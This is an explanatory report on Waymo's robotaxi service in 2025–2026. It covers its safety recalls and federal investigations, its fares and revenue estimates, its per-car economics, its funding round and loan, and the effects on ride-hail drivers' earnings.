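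In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), about school buses, NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped bus, what part remote assistance had played, and how the software had changed since March 2020. It also requested video of every possible violation, starting at least 30 seconds beforehand. A company that doesn't answer fully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

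NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers a case from first inquiry to recall. The agency opened an evaluation in May 2024 and asked Waymo about seven collisions with chains or gates. Waymo was already working on a software fix, and every car had it by December 26, 2024. In the meantime, Waymo told NHTSA about nine more such collisions. None of the 16 caused an injury. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on May 1, 2025, four months after the last car got the new software.

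Waymo owns its fleet and installs recall updates itself, so the cars don't go to a workshop and there are no customers to notify. A recall may also concern a fault that no longer exists. In its standard letter about the flood recall, NHTSA still reminded Waymo to submit a draft of its notice to owners.

The letter also told Waymo to file an amended report because the first one contained no permanent remedy. NHTSA doesn't approve an update before Waymo releases it. If incidents continue, the agency can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate, which can lead to another recall.

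| Filed | Cars | Defect | Remedy at the time of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12, 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | Complete since December 2024 |
| December 10, 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on past stopped school buses | Complete since November |
| May 6, 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | Temporary limits only |
| June 17, 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones at speed | Update under way |
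| November 19, 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | None yet, no freeway driving |
| November 19, 2026 | 4,488 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | Complete since November 6 |

The number of cars in the last two rows comes from Rivers.

Waymo filed both of its 2025 recalls after it had finished the repairs. In 2026 it filed two recalls without a permanent remedy. This is partly to Waymo's credit, since the public learned of those faults sooner, but it also suggests that the newer faults are harder to fix.

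### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after a news report about one of its cars in Georgia. According to NHTSA, the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus. It passed near students getting off on one side, then went past the extended stop sign on the other.

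Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software version dated August 20, 2025 changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, according to the recall report NHTSA published, the software sometimes classified a Waymo waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus's stop sign was still out. The features had not caused this behavior before the update.

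Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and wrote a fix that makes the cars prioritize waiting for the bus over getting out of the way. The fix reached every car by mid-November. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

The Austin school district counted 19 school bus safety violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving at certain times of day, and Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company had done so. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its software fixes were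 enough.

Austin officials counted at least five more violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating the Austin incidents, including one on January 12, 2026, and one on January 14 involving a bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB intends to issue safety recommendations, but it can't order a recall.

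On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of the cars. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* lists it as RQ26006. The agency opened the query because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished the update. If only about five of Austin's 19 violations came after the update, NHTSA's list must include several later incidents that are missing from the two school districts' totals.

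The fix may have worked for the cause it targeted but left others in place. In at least one later case, the car passed the bus after a remote assistance worker gave it wrong information. No change to the rule about priority vehicles would have prevented that.

Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time and a violation only leads to a citation if a camera or a witness catches it. The number of times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus would be more useful. Without it, nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can tell whether Waymo's cars illegally pass buses more often than human drivers do.

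### Flooded roads

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected that the water might be impassable, but the car slowed down and kept going. In the recall report that NHTSA published, Waymo describes this as a general defect on faster roads, where a car may slow for such water without stopping.

Waymo left the field for the cause blank. One plausible explanation is that the software avoided stopping for water because most water on a road is shallow enough to cross, and stopping for every puddle in a fast lane would soon cause a rear-end crash. If so, the software gave too little weight to the rarer risk of deep water.

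The same day, Waymo limited where the cars could go by changing their maps and adding weather restrictions that keep them away from faster roads when flooding is likely. These limits protect passengers only as well as Waymo can predict flooding. A burst water main on a dry day, for example, could still flood a road that the map allows. In May, Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy, which presumably has to make the car stop for floodwater.

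### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures began in Phoenix, where one Waymo on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19 drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, said the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge.

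Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. The company gave two causes in the recall report that NHTSA published. Sometimes the software didn't recognize the construction zone, and at other times it gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

The update made the software better at recognizing construction zones, ranked them above other hazards, and slowed cars that might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistance workers more ways to help a car that had entered one. Every driverless car had the new software by June 29.

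Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway driving on June 25, but Hubbard dates the return to the end of July, more than two months after the halt. The first trips in June were probably tests without public riders. According to Quartz, Waymo stressed at the time that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily.

The remedy didn't prevent more closed-lane incidents. Rivers reports eight between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on November 5, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Around the same time, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

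California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban covers both Waymo's driverless-testing permit and its deployment permit (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo therefore can't test a fix on a California freeway with an empty car. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problem (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

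Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets too, although the DMV's order covers only California. This was the second such halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The new recall followed on November 19. Waymo said that it was still working on the remedy and that the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

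The June report lists 13 cars that entered construction zones in April and May. The November recall lists 11 incidents in less than six weeks. The rate per mile may have fallen because Waymo's fleet grew, but road workers have reason to care about the total number of entries. They have been lucky that the entries so far were harmless, and a few dozen are too few to show much about how often a car would hit someone if such entries continued for years.

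### Police, ambulances and fire engines

The other November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The Waymo obeyed the officer at first, but then something briefly blocked its view. The software apparently acted as if the order to stop had ended once the officer was out of sight, whereas a person would have remembered it. Waymo finished the update on November 6, too recently to judge whether it works.

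In July 2026, NHTSA's head told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, also reported that the demand went to the industry, not to Waymo alone. The deadline was the end of the month, according to Newsradio WOOD 1300's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

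San Francisco's fire department had complained about robotaxis getting in its way long before a Waymo blocked an ambulance during the Austin shooting. By August 2023, it had logged more than 50 such cases involving Waymo or its rival Cruise.

Stopping to request remote help is cautious for a Waymo on an ordinary street, but at a fire, where hoses cross the road and people wave from several directions, the stopped car gets in the way. A firefighter can shout at a human driver to back up, but with a Waymo may have to wait for a remote worker or climb in and move the car.

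The school bus fault came from features meant to move a Waymo out of the way of priority vehicles. Simply making the cars move sooner therefore won't solve the problem, because a change that clears the road for an ambulance can also send a car past a school bus. The software has to distinguish between the two situations.

Waymo's June freeway update improved how its cars respond to emergency vehicles in construction zones. A California law that took effect in July 2026 also lets emergency officials electronically order companies to keep their cars out of an area, and the companies have two minutes to act. This should help at a large fire, where officials have time to draw a boundary, but it would help less when an ambulance meets a stopped Waymo on the way. The incident on Interstate 280 came more than three months after NHTSA's deadline, so Waymo's trouble with emergency services had not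 ended.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes, adding to the jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote assistance worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the street for a response.

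Requests for help could back up quickly at Waymo's February 2026 staffing level of about 70 workers on duty worldwide. If 500 cars sent requests at once, each worker would have about seven to handle. Even if each request took only 30 seconds, the last car would wait three and a half minutes, and many cars would need help again at the next traffic light that was out.

Waymo said it had introduced these checks early on and would now adapt them to a larger fleet. It promised to give the cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, and to improve its emergency plans. Both changes address the cause, but Waymo can't tell from ordinary service whether they are enough, because the backlog forms only when a large part of a city loses power at once.

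### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. According to NHTSA, the child ran across the street toward the school from behind a double-parked SUV. Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA the same day and said the child had minor injuries.

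Waymo said the car braked hard as soon as the child came into view, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. It also said that, based on its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

NHTSA is investigating whether the car was driving cautiously enough beforehand, given how close it was to a school at that hour. A slightly lower speed could have made a large difference. By the standard braking formula, a car that can slow from 17 to 6 mph over a certain distance can stop completely over that distance from about 16 mph. A careful parent driving past the same school might well have slowed down by more than that 1 mph or so. Waymo's comparison with a human driver doesn't settle whether the car was cautious enough, because it assumes the human starts at the same speed.

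The NTSB opened its own investigation of the crash. Neither agency had announced a conclusion by late November.

| Opened | Agency | Subject | State in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | NHTSA | Collisions with gates, chains and other objects | Closed in July 2025 |
| October 2025 | NHTSA | Passing stopped school buses | Followed by the December 2025 recall |
| January 2026 | NTSB | School bus incidents in Austin | Open |
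| January 2026 | NHTSA and NTSB | Child struck in Santa Monica | Open |
| November 2026 | NHTSA | Adequacy of the school bus update | Open |

### Citing a car with no driver

Whether police can ticket a Waymo depends on the state. Texas law treats the owner of a self-driving system as the car's operator when the car breaks a traffic rule, so the company gets the citation. School bus cameras make ticketing even easier because they record the license plate, and the penalty goes to the registered owner.

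In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because the state's rules assumed a human driver. Since July 2026, California officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV.

The notice carries no automatic fine, but an ordinary traffic fine would hardly matter to a company of Waymo's size. The freeway ban showed that Waymo has more to lose when the agency that issues its permits has a record of repeated violations.

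### One fault in every car

When a Waymo misjudges a row of cones, the mistake matters more than a human driver's because thousands of other cars share its software and could make the same mistake. On Route 101 in November, three Waymos entered the same closure, and whatever the company learned from the first car's mistake didn't reach the next two in time.

A growing fleet also runs into rare situations more often. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week. A situation that comes up once in 10 million miles would have occurred about every five weeks. In late November 2026, at 6 million miles a week, it would occur every 12 days, even if the software were as good as before.

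Because its cars share software, Waymo can correct all of them without retraining anyone. It imposed the flood restrictions on the whole fleet in one day, but new software takes longer. The school bus fix and the June freeway update each took about two weeks to reach every car, and the gate and chain update took seven weeks. Waymo releases software in stages so that it can catch a bad version before every car has it. However, the first known school bus incident came only after Waymo had widely distributed the version that caused the problem.

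### Whether Waymo is expanding too fast

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) presents critics' argument that as Waymo spreads to more cities, its cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for. The dates give this argument some support. Waymo opened in four new cities in September 2026 and announced further expansion at the end of October, when closed-lane incidents were already accumulating.

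Waymo replies that its cars outperform comparable human drivers and drastically reduce crashes with injuries. It also says it restricts its own service when it finds a problem, as it did on the freeways in May. Its crash record is a strong argument against taking the cars off the road altogether, but a weaker response to the complaint about repairs, because school bus and freeway incidents both continued after Waymo told NHTSA that it had remedied the faults.

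The critics' case against expanding to new cities is less convincing. The freeway incidents listed in Waymo's June report happened in Phoenix and the Bay Area, its two oldest markets, and the school bus fault came from a software change that affected every city, so staying out of Denver or Tampa would not have prevented either problem. Waymo's mistake was returning to the freeways before showing that its cars could reliably stay out of closed lanes.

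## What the service costs, earns and needs in capital

Waymo is losing money, and it has to pay for each new car before the car earns anything. Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for Waymo, so outsiders have to estimate its finances from fares, vehicle prices and the combined results of a group of companies that includes Waymo.

### What Waymo pays for

A robotaxi company saves the driver's wages but takes on costs that Uber and Lyft leave to their drivers, starting with the car.

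| Cost | Who does the work | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and driving systems | Geely and Hyundai build the cars, Waymo and Magna equip them | Number of cars |
| Charging | Waymo and its charging partners | Miles, including empty ones |
| Cleaning and repairs | Flexdrive and Moove | Cars, rides and miles |
| Remote assistance | Workers in the United States and the Philippines | Cars on the road |
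| Insurance | Insurers | Miles and claims |
| Mapping and local testing | Waymo | New territory |
| Research and software | Waymo, partly with Google's AI models | Waymo's ambitions, hardly the number of cars |

Waymo publishes almost none of these costs. Insurance should be relatively cheap, since Swiss Re found far fewer claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, but Waymo hasn't said what it pays. The depot payroll grows with the fleet because, as Stumpf points out, people still have to vacuum the cars and plug them in.

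Waymo has to map and test in a city for months before it collects a fare there, but it can use the same software in 20,000 cars as in 4,000. The argument that Waymo will become profitable as it grows depends mostly on this reuse of software.

### Fares compared with Uber and Lyft

The most recent large price study comes from Obi (2026), whose app compares ride-hailing prices. The study used nearly 95,000 simulated ride requests in San Francisco and the South Bay between late November 2025 and January 1, 2026, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). The results therefore show what the apps quoted, not what passengers paid.

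Molla reported that Tesla's average ride cost $8.17, about half as much as comparable rides with Waymo, Uber or Lyft. That implies a Waymo ride on the same routes cost about $16. Tesla's customers waited nearly 16 minutes on average, compared with about three to six minutes for the other services. Tesla had about 156 cars in the area and Waymo had roughly 1,000, which probably explains most of the difference in waiting times.

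An earlier Obi study compared nearly 90,000 quotes in San Francisco for the same times and routes from March 25 to April 25, 2025. Waymo's average quote was $20.43, Uber's was $15.58 and Lyft's was $14.44, CleanTechnica reported. Waymo was 31 percent more expensive than Uber and 41 percent more expensive than Lyft.

Those quotes leave out tips, which Waymo's passengers don't pay. A 20 percent tip would raise the average cost of an Uber ride to about $18.70 and close almost two-thirds of the gap. The gap may also have narrowed since then. If Tesla charged about half as much as each of its three rivals in the winter study, the rivals' fares must have been fairly close, though the ratio is too rounded to tell how close.

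Waymo's fares rise with demand. At peak hours in the spring 2025 study, a Waymo cost about $11 more than a Lyft and nearly $9.50 more than an Uber, according to *Waymo rides cost more than Uber or Lyft*. Waymo's prices also varied more than its rivals'. Obi's Anburajan suggested that Waymo's pricing was less sophisticated because Uber and Lyft have had more than a decade to refine theirs. Supply also matters, because higher fares draw more human drivers onto the road, whereas Waymo has the same number of cars at 6 p.m. as at 3 a.m. and can only ration them by price or waiting time.

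In June 2026 Waymo began inviting some frequent riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix to join Premier, a membership program. Premier costs $29.99 a month and gives members priority for pickups, according to Waymo (2026). Members also get 10 percent of each fare back as credit (more at busy times), up to five free cancellations a month and early access in new cities. At $20.43 a ride, the basic credit covers the fee after 15 rides a month. Priority pickups cost Waymo little, but they make other riders wait longer when cars are scarce.

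### Estimates of Waymo's revenue

Sacra's *Waymo trades fares for demand* estimates that by February 2026 Waymo was earning about $355 million a year from roughly 500,000 rides a week, or $13.65 a ride. That is a third less than Obi's average for San Francisco. The estimate seems to mix two dates, because Waymo didn't report 500,000 rides a week until March. At the roughly 400,000 it reported for February, the same revenue comes to about $17 a ride.

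Multiplying Obi's $20.43 fare by 500,000 rides a week gives about $530 million a year. Waymo probably earns less than that from those rides, because San Francisco is an expensive market and Waymo gives up part of the fare on rides booked through Uber. FutureSearch also cites $355 million, but it takes that figure from another source, so it isn't a second estimate.

Alphabet includes Waymo in a segment called Other Bets, which had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, Hong reported. That rate, about $1.5 billion a year, is an upper limit on Waymo's revenue because the segment also includes the internet provider GFiber.

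| Method | Revenue a year |
|---|---|
| Sacra's estimate | $355 million |
| 500,000 rides a week at $20.43 | $530 million |
| All of Other Bets, third quarter of 2026 times four | $1.5 billion (upper limit) |

A range of $350 million to $600 million for autumn 2026 is reasonable, allowing for some growth in rides since March.

Waymo's growth barely shows in the revenue of Alphabet's Other Bets segment. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) gives $382 million for the second quarter of 2026, only $9 million more than a year earlier, although Waymo's weekly rides had roughly doubled. Even at $13.65 each, another 250,000 rides a week would add about $44 million a quarter, so revenue elsewhere in the segment must have fallen. The drop most likely came from Verily, a health company. Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information* lists Verily's services as a main source of Other Bets revenue, but the 2026 filing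 mentions only autonomous transport and internet services.

### What one car might earn

A rough calculation shows whether a Waymo car can pay for itself. Few of the inputs come from Waymo.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rides per car per day | 18 to 23 | Estimated from ride and recall counts |
| Average fare | $20.43 or $13.65 | Estimated, from Obi's quotes and Sacra's revenue figure |
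| Equipped car | $110,000 or $200,000 | Estimated by the press |
| Working life | 5 years, no resale value | Assumed |
| Passenger miles per ride | 4.25 | Disclosed for California |
| Empty miles per ride | 3.9 | Disclosed for California |
| Charging, tires and repairs | $0.30 a mile | Assumed |
| Cleaning and depot space | $40 a day | Assumed |
| Remote assistance | $14 a day | Staffing disclosed, $25 an hour assumed |
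| Insurance | $20 a day | Assumed |

The two vehicle prices are roughly those of an Ojai, including import duty, and an I-Pace. With 70 people on duty around the clock for 3,000 cars, remote assistance uses about 34 minutes of staff time per car per day.

At 18 rides a day and the higher fare, a car takes in $368 a day. Its $110,000 purchase price, spread over five years, comes to $60 a day. Driving 147 miles a day costs $44, including $21 for miles without a passenger. Cleaning, remote assistance and insurance cost another $74. That leaves $189 a day, with the difference due to rounding.

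| Rides a day | Price of the car | Left over at $20.43 a ride | Left over at $13.65 a ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | $110,000 | $189 | $67 |
| 18 | $200,000 | $140 | $18 |
| 23 | $110,000 | $279 | $123 |
| 23 | $200,000 | $230 | $74 |

The fare makes the biggest difference. At 18 rides a day, moving from the lower fare to the higher one adds $122 per car per day. Going from 18 rides to 23 adds $56 to $90, depending on the fare, and replacing a $200,000 car with a $110,000 minivan adds $49. The minivan's lower price helps less than it might seem to, because Waymo spreads the saving over thousands of rides.

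The rows for 18 rides are probably closer to the truth, since the best-matched counts give 19.

Empty miles look cheap at $21 a day, but they also take up time in which the car could have carried someone.

The assumed costs could easily be wrong. With 18 rides a day and a $110,000 car, the whole surplus would disappear if running costs were 57 percent higher than assumed at the lower fare, or about 160 percent higher at the higher fare. The assumed life of five years means about 270,000 miles per car, which is a lot for a vehicle that carries passengers all day. If a $110,000 car lasted only three years, it would cost another $40 a day.

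The result also leaves out mapping, research, offices, interest and any share of the fare that goes to Uber or Lyft. It suggests only that a reasonably busy car can cover its own costs.

### Losses in Alphabet's accounts

Other Bets loses far more than a few thousand taxis could earn back.

| Period | Other Bets revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.53 billion | $4.10 billion |
| 2024 | $1.65 billion | $4.44 billion |
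| 2025 | $1.54 billion | $7.52 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $1.17 billion | $5.95 billion |

The yearly figures come from Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*. Nearly half of the 2025 loss came in the last quarter, which lost $3.6 billion. That was about two and a half times the previous quarter's loss, so it probably included a large one-off cost. One possibility is employee pay in Waymo shares, which becomes more expensive when the company's valuation rises, as it did in February 2026.

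The loss for the third quarter of 2026 was $2.05 billion, compared with $1.43 billion a year earlier. FutureSearch expects a loss of about $8 billion for the whole year. Alphabet attributes the increase in the first-half loss mainly to employee pay and fees for outside services. Those fees might include payments to the companies that run Waymo's depots, but Alphabet doesn't break them down.

Waymo isn't responsible for all of the Other Bets loss, because the segment also includes the drone delivery company Wing, the longevity research company Calico and Alphabet's experimental lab, X. Waymo probably accounts for most of it, since it is the only one adding more than a hundred vehicles a month and expanding to many new cities, but its exact share isn't public.

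The third-quarter loss comes to about $22 million a day. At 18 rides per car per day, with every car costing $110,000, a fleet of 4,488 would have between $300,000 and $850,000 a day left over. Even half of the loss would be far larger than that. Either most of Waymo's spending goes on things other than running taxis day to day, or the assumed running costs are much too low.

GFiber is due to combine with another internet provider, Astound, in late 2026, and its results will leave Other Bets when the deal closes. The segment's revenue should then be a much better guide to Waymo's.

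Alphabet can afford the losses. It made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter, about 20 times what Other Bets lost. Whether it will keep covering them is less certain, because it spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the same quarter, mostly for AI, and Waymo has to compete with data centers for funding.

### The $16 billion round and the $5 billion loan

In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. The valuation includes the new money, so investors valued the existing business at $110 billion. Five years earlier, analysts had estimated Waymo's value at about $30 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The outside investors Dragoneer, DST Global and Sequoia Capital led the round, according to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth*.

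Most of the $16 billion Waymo raised seems to have come from its parent, Alphabet. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) put Alphabet's contribution at $13 billion, which would leave about $3 billion from other investors. Waymo hasn't confirmed the split, but it is consistent with Alphabet's accounts, which show about $3.2 billion received in the first quarter of 2026 from selling stakes in companies it controls. Alphabet doesn't name those companies.

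If that is right, outsiders bought only 2 or 3 percent of Waymo. The $126 billion valuation is about 355 times Sacra's revenue estimate, and it reflects what a small group of investors would pay for a small stake. A public share sale would be a harder test of that valuation, and Fortune wrote that the round might revive speculation about one.

Waymo closed the loan, its first debt financing, on October 8. Some accounts date it to September, but Waymo was still looking for lenders then. Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street led the lenders. Waymo first sought more than $3 billion and then raised the amount to $5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Complement our equity financing with debt*).

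One of Octus's sources said that even a loan of $2 billion to $3 billion would be among the largest ever to a company with negative EBITDA, which means a company that loses money before counting interest, taxes and the declining value of its assets. Such loans are unusual because lenders need interest payments and can't wait for growth as shareholders can.

Waymo's debt carries an interest rate 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Dina. That margin alone costs about $260 million a year, nearly three-quarters of Sacra's estimate of Waymo's revenue, and Waymo pays the benchmark rate on top. Alphabet's credit lines cost only 1.5 to 2.25 points above the benchmark. The difference suggests that the lenders are relying mainly on Waymo's finances and that Alphabet hasn't fully guaranteed the debt.

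The 16,000 cars Waymo still needs to reach its goal of 20,000 would cost about $1.8 billion at $111,000 each, so the loan could pay for all of them and leave more than $3 billion for depots, chargers and losses. The losses require more capital than the cars. If Waymo accounted for the whole Other Bets loss and that loss stayed at the third quarter's level, the $21 billion from both deals would cover about two and a half years of losses. The money could last longer, because part of the loss belongs to other companies and part is employee pay in shares rather than cash.

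### What Uber and Lyft gain and risk

Waymo, Uber and Lyft haven't published how they divide fares. According to Sacra, Waymo shares fares because a parked car keeps losing value and Uber already has the customers to fill it.

The car, depot and insurance cost the same however many people ride, so one more ride costs Waymo only an estimated $2.45 or so for the extra miles. If Uber kept 30 percent of a $13.65 fare, a purely illustrative share, Waymo would still gain about $7. Waymo comes out ahead if the car would otherwise be empty, but it loses Uber's share of the fare if the car could have carried a passenger from Waymo's own app.

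This would explain why Waymo leans on partners in new markets and drops them in established ones, as it did with Uber in Phoenix.

Uber can sell robotaxi rides without buying robotaxis, but its customers may grow used to Waymo and switch to Waymo's app. Oh reported that JPMorgan analysts expect Waymo to have 7 percent of the American ride-share market by 2030, partly by taking share from Uber and Lyft, and think the figure could be higher. Uber is protecting itself by working with other robotaxi developers, including the two it has chosen for Munich.

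Lyft is somewhat better placed in Nashville, where it has no exclusive rights to lose. Its subsidiary Flexdrive is also paid to maintain the cars, whichever app a passenger uses. But maintenance is a smaller business than running the app passengers book through, and Waymo could hire someone else to do it.

### Whether growth will bring profit

Growth should lower several of Waymo's costs per ride. Software costs are spread over more cars, a denser fleet has shorter drives to each pickup, and newer models are cheaper. Paying $110,000 per vehicle instead of $200,000 would save about $360 million a year on a fleet of 20,000 vehicles that last five years. Konstantine Buhler, a partner at Sequoia, which stands to gain a lot if he is right, also says that Waymo has a "compounding data advantage", meaning that more driving produces better software.

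Expanding the fleet to 20,000 cars wouldn't make Waymo profitable. At 18 rides a day per car, the additional 16,000 cars, bought for $110,000 each, would contribute between $0.4 billion and $1.1 billion a year toward covering losses, depending on the fare. Other Bets, the Alphabet segment that includes Waymo, is losing about $8 billion a year. Even at the higher fare, Waymo would need roughly 116,000 more cars to cover that whole loss, or 58,000 if it accounted for half of it. To become profitable sooner, Waymo would have to hold down spending on research and new cities while the fleet grew.

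Idle cars could prevent even this. At the lower fare, a $110,000 car needs about 12 rides a day to break even. Waymo's cars outside California may already be close to that level if the national ride total hasn't grown since March, though they have a comfortable margin if it has. Waymo is about to multiply its fleet, but in California its cars gave fewer rides in the third quarter even though they drove more miles.

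Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber’s Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) reports a study that found Uber and Lyft more profitable and adaptable than robotaxi operators. Waymo has to own enough cars for peak demand and keep paying for them when demand is low, a cost Uber and Lyft avoid because drivers supply their own cars. The researchers also warn that more robotaxis could increase congestion and waiting times. Slower traffic would hurt Waymo directly because each car would complete fewer rides.

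Price competition is probably the greatest danger. Waymo needs about $9.90 a ride to break even on a $110,000 car that gives 18 rides a day. At Tesla's average fare of $8.17, the same car would lose $31 a day. Tesla was still paying someone to sit in each car in the Bay Area, so its fares there may have been a temporary way to attract customers. Tesla also needs permits before it can offer fully driverless rides in California, and an analyst at Barclays says getting them could take until 2027. That gives Waymo some time, but a rival with cheap cars and shorter waits could force Waymo's fares down much faster than its costs can fall.

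Slow city openings tie up money too. By August 2026 Waymo had spent roughly $250 million, including duty, on about 2,900 imported Ojais that weren't yet carrying passengers. Preparing a city can take more than a year, as in Nashville, and Waymo doesn't expect to open in Singapore until 2028. The freeway ban also makes long trips, which usually bring the highest fares, slower and less attractive.

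## Effects on drivers and other workers

A Waymo ride takes work from a human driver only if the passenger would otherwise have called an Uber, a Lyft or a taxi. Some passengers would have driven themselves, taken a bus or stayed at home. Drivers in Waymo's biggest cities have probably lost some trips to it, but the studies so far can't separate Waymo's effect from everything else that changed there in 2025 and 2026.

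### How robotaxis can change driving work

Robotaxis can affect drivers in four ways, and each would look different in the data.

| What robotaxis do | Human-driven trips | Drivers' pay |
|---|---|---|
| Take existing rides | Fall | Fewer trips per hour, so hourly pay falls at first |
| Push fares down | May rise, because cheaper rides attract customers | Less per trip, unless the apps take a smaller cut |
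| Draw new riders | Little change | Little change |
| Leave drivers the trips the cars can't serve | Fall, but trips outside the service area remain | More per trip if those trips are longer, but perhaps longer waits |

Hourly pay can fail to reflect lost work because drivers can quit. Suppose 100 drivers share 200 trips an hour and robotaxis take 20 of them. Each driver drops from 2 trips an hour to 1.8. If ten drivers then quit, the other 90 return to 2 trips an hour and their hourly pay recovers, although a tenth of the work is gone. The loss would show up in total hours worked.

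In Austin and Atlanta, where Uber's app offers both Waymo cars and human drivers, the effect on drivers depends largely on how the app assigns rides. Drivers get only the rides that Waymos don't take if the app always tries a Waymo first, but they may lose little if it uses Waymos where drivers are scarce. UCLA Anderson Review describes research suggesting that, depending on how rides are assigned, robotaxis don't necessarily harm drivers and might even benefit them.

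### Drivers' earnings in five cities

Most of the evidence comes from Gridwise, which makes an app that drivers use to track their trips and earnings. Gridwise compares cities that have robotaxis with either the whole country or the rest of the country.

| Period | Measure | Robotaxi cities | Nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay | San Francisco −6.9%, Austin −5.3%, Los Angeles −4.7%, Phoenix −3.8% | +1.0% |
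| Late 2024 to late 2025 | Trips per hour | −5.3% in five cities | Fell about half as fast |
| Spring 2024 to spring 2026 | Share of the fare kept by the apps | −17.6% in five cities | +6.9% |

The first row comes from The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, and the 5.3 percent drop in trips per hour comes from Quartz. The fifth city is Atlanta. Gridwise Analytics (2026) reported in January that hourly pay was falling in three of the five cities while rising nationwide.

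Up to the end of 2025, the figures were consistent with robotaxis taking existing rides from drivers. Drivers waited longer between trips and earned less per hour, and pay fell most in San Francisco, where Waymo has the most cars.

The 2026 data fit that account less well. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* found that San Francisco's drivers earned 16 percent more per quarter in spring 2026 than two years earlier. The median price of a ride there stayed at $16.95, but the apps' median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip. Across the five cities, average bonus pay rose from $0.50 to $1.43 a trip, while other incentives fell from $0.41 to $0.18.

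Competition from Waymo may have kept Uber and Lyft from raising prices in San Francisco, even as prices rose nationally. Uber's median price nationwide rose 10.3 percent in the year to spring 2026, according to Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft*. The two companies may also have taken a smaller fee in San Francisco to keep drivers on the road, in which case they, rather than drivers, have so far borne the cost of the competition there.

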